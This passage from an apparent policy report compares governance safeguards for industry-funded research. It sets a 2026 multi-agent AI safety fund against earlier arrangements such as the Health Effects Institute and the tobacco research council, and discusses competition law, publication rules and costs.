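The table compares the $10 million multi-agent fund of 2026 with the five older arrangements. It also marks whether each feature of the 2026 fund is public, partly public or not stated.

| Arrangement | Who sets the agenda | Who picks projects | Who can stop the money | Who controls publication | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | The institute, with sponsors' advice | Independent committee | Sponsors, but only by leaving the whole institute | Researchers, plus a compulsory full report | All results, with reviewers' commentary |
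| Council for Tobacco Research | Cigarette companies | Scientific board for some grants; lawyers and companies for others | Cigarette companies | No known common rule | Many papers, but not how lawyers chose projects |
| NSF and Amazon | Both funders | NSF alone | Each funder, for its own share | Researchers, who must publish promptly | Rules, winners and NSF's share |
| AI Safety Fund | The Forum, since 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Winners, without individual sums |
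| Alignment Project | UK AISI, with expert advisers | Expert panel; funders may also score | Each funder, under its own terms | Depends on the funder | Criteria, winners and the government's contract |
| 2026 multi-agent fund | **Public:** the partners, drawing on three named documents | **Partly public:** the partners jointly, by published criteria; no named reviewers or recusal rules | **Partly public:** Schmidt Sciences decides yearly; other partners' rules unknown | **Partly public:** Google.org's conditions are known, ARIA's are not | **Not stated,** beyond a plan to name the winners |

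The 2026 fund differs most from the Health Effects Institute and the NSF programme in letting a company help choose the projects. The Alignment Project has a comparable rule, which allows each funder to score proposals. But Google DeepMind has been a partner in the 2026 fund from the start, and one of its papers helped inspire the call, so it has had more chances to influence the fund than OpenAI had to influence the Alignment Project.

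The other partners offer some protection, since three of the four that judge proposals are not companies. But they do not oppose Google as the EPA opposed the vehicle makers. ARIA is not a regulator, and it wants businesses to adopt agents that trade with one another. CAIF has the strongest reason to emphasise the dangers, but two of its five trustees work for Google DeepMind.

The tobacco council's history also suggests checking, when the partners announce their awards, whether projects paid for by different partners all went through the same joint review.

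### What competition law allows

Rival companies that fund research together must also follow competition law, which forbids agreements that restrict competition but is fairly lenient toward joint research. In the United States, a 1984 Act requires courts to weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harms instead of condemning it automatically. If the companies notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who successfully sues them can normally recover only the actual loss, not the usual three times that amount.

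The European Union automatically exempts many joint research agreements between competitors if their combined market share is no more than 25% and they meet other conditions, such as giving every party access to the final results. The UK has a similar rule. The largest AI developers could easily exceed 25% together. Exceeding the limit would not make their agreement illegal, but their lawyers would have to assess it individually. Paying a university that does not sell anything in the market usually raises little concern.

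Several AI companies could lawfully pay for a study of whether purchasing agents pad their orders, agree on how to measure padding, and publish the results. They could not use the project's meetings to fix the price of their agents or to share sales plans that the research did not require. They would also risk breaking the law if they agreed that none would release an agent with better safeguards than the others.

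The case of the German car makers shows that this danger is real. They met to discuss technology for cleaning diesel exhaust, which was lawful, but they also agreed not to compete on cleaning it more thoroughly than the law required. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the cartel.

Apart from any effect on bias, an outside administrator can collect confidential information from each company without showing it to the others. The AI Safety Fund lost some of that separation when Meridian closed. The 2026 fund needs it less because Google DeepMind is the only AI developer among the partners. Companies should not use competition law as an excuse to withhold information about dangers. US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law, and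 a weakness in a protocol such as A2A is much the same kind of information.

### Evidence and cost

Full publication is the safeguard with the strongest evidence behind it. Unpublished trials accounted for most of the sponsors' advantage in Oostrom's drug data, and the Health Effects Institute addresses the same problem by requiring a final report. This would add little work for a multi-agent team, because software can log every run automatically. Funding would probably be the bigger obstacle, since a company may hesitate to pay for a comparison of models if it knows that a defeat will be published.

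Reanalysis by an outside team also worked, in the Six Cities study. It took years there but would be much quicker for a simulated market. The earlier estimate for running one model in one setup of *Worse Together* was $34,000. At that price, repeating one such test for each of ten $1 million projects would cost $340,000, or 3.4% of the fund. The outside team would have to start before the companies retired the models.

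The case for keeping sponsors out of selection rests on the contrast between the institute and the tobacco council, and on common sense. NSF showed that a company will accept such a rule, but nobody has compared the projects NSF chose with those Amazon would have picked. The rule also excludes some expertise, since Amazon could not tell the reviewers if it had already solved a problem. Companies could supply much of that knowledge through written comments on a shortlist, which the other partners would be free to ignore.

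Reviewing proposals need not take long. NSF aimed to decide within six months of a deadline. UK AISI planned to take about ten weeks, including time to help teams improve their proposals, but it announced the winners a few months later than planned.

Losing the choice of research does not seem to deter companies from funding it. Amazon, OpenAI and dozens of vehicle makers have all paid for research they didn't choose. They may have been unusually willing, though, and companies that refused such terms would not appear in any list of sponsors. The tobacco council spent an average of about $4 million a year up to 1986. If vehicle makers matched the EPA's grant for 2015–2020, they paid a similar amount each year, but in dollars worth much less. Companies may pay more for research they control, or the cigarette makers may have been more desperate.

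The remaining safeguards are plausible, but there is little direct evidence that they work. Having a co-funder with opposing interests probably helped the Health Effects Institute a great deal. This arrangement would be difficult to copy, because the EPA and the vehicle makers came together only after a legal requirement and years of bad relations. An outside administrator adds fees and another organisation that can fail. Publishing each partner's contribution to each project costs almost nothing, but it might put off a donor who prefers privacy.

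Staying out of policy debates may have helped people on both sides trust the institute's air pollution research, but it would be a much bigger sacrifice for this field. If CAIF had followed the same rule, it could not have proposed the multi-agent risks that later drafts of the European code of practice included.
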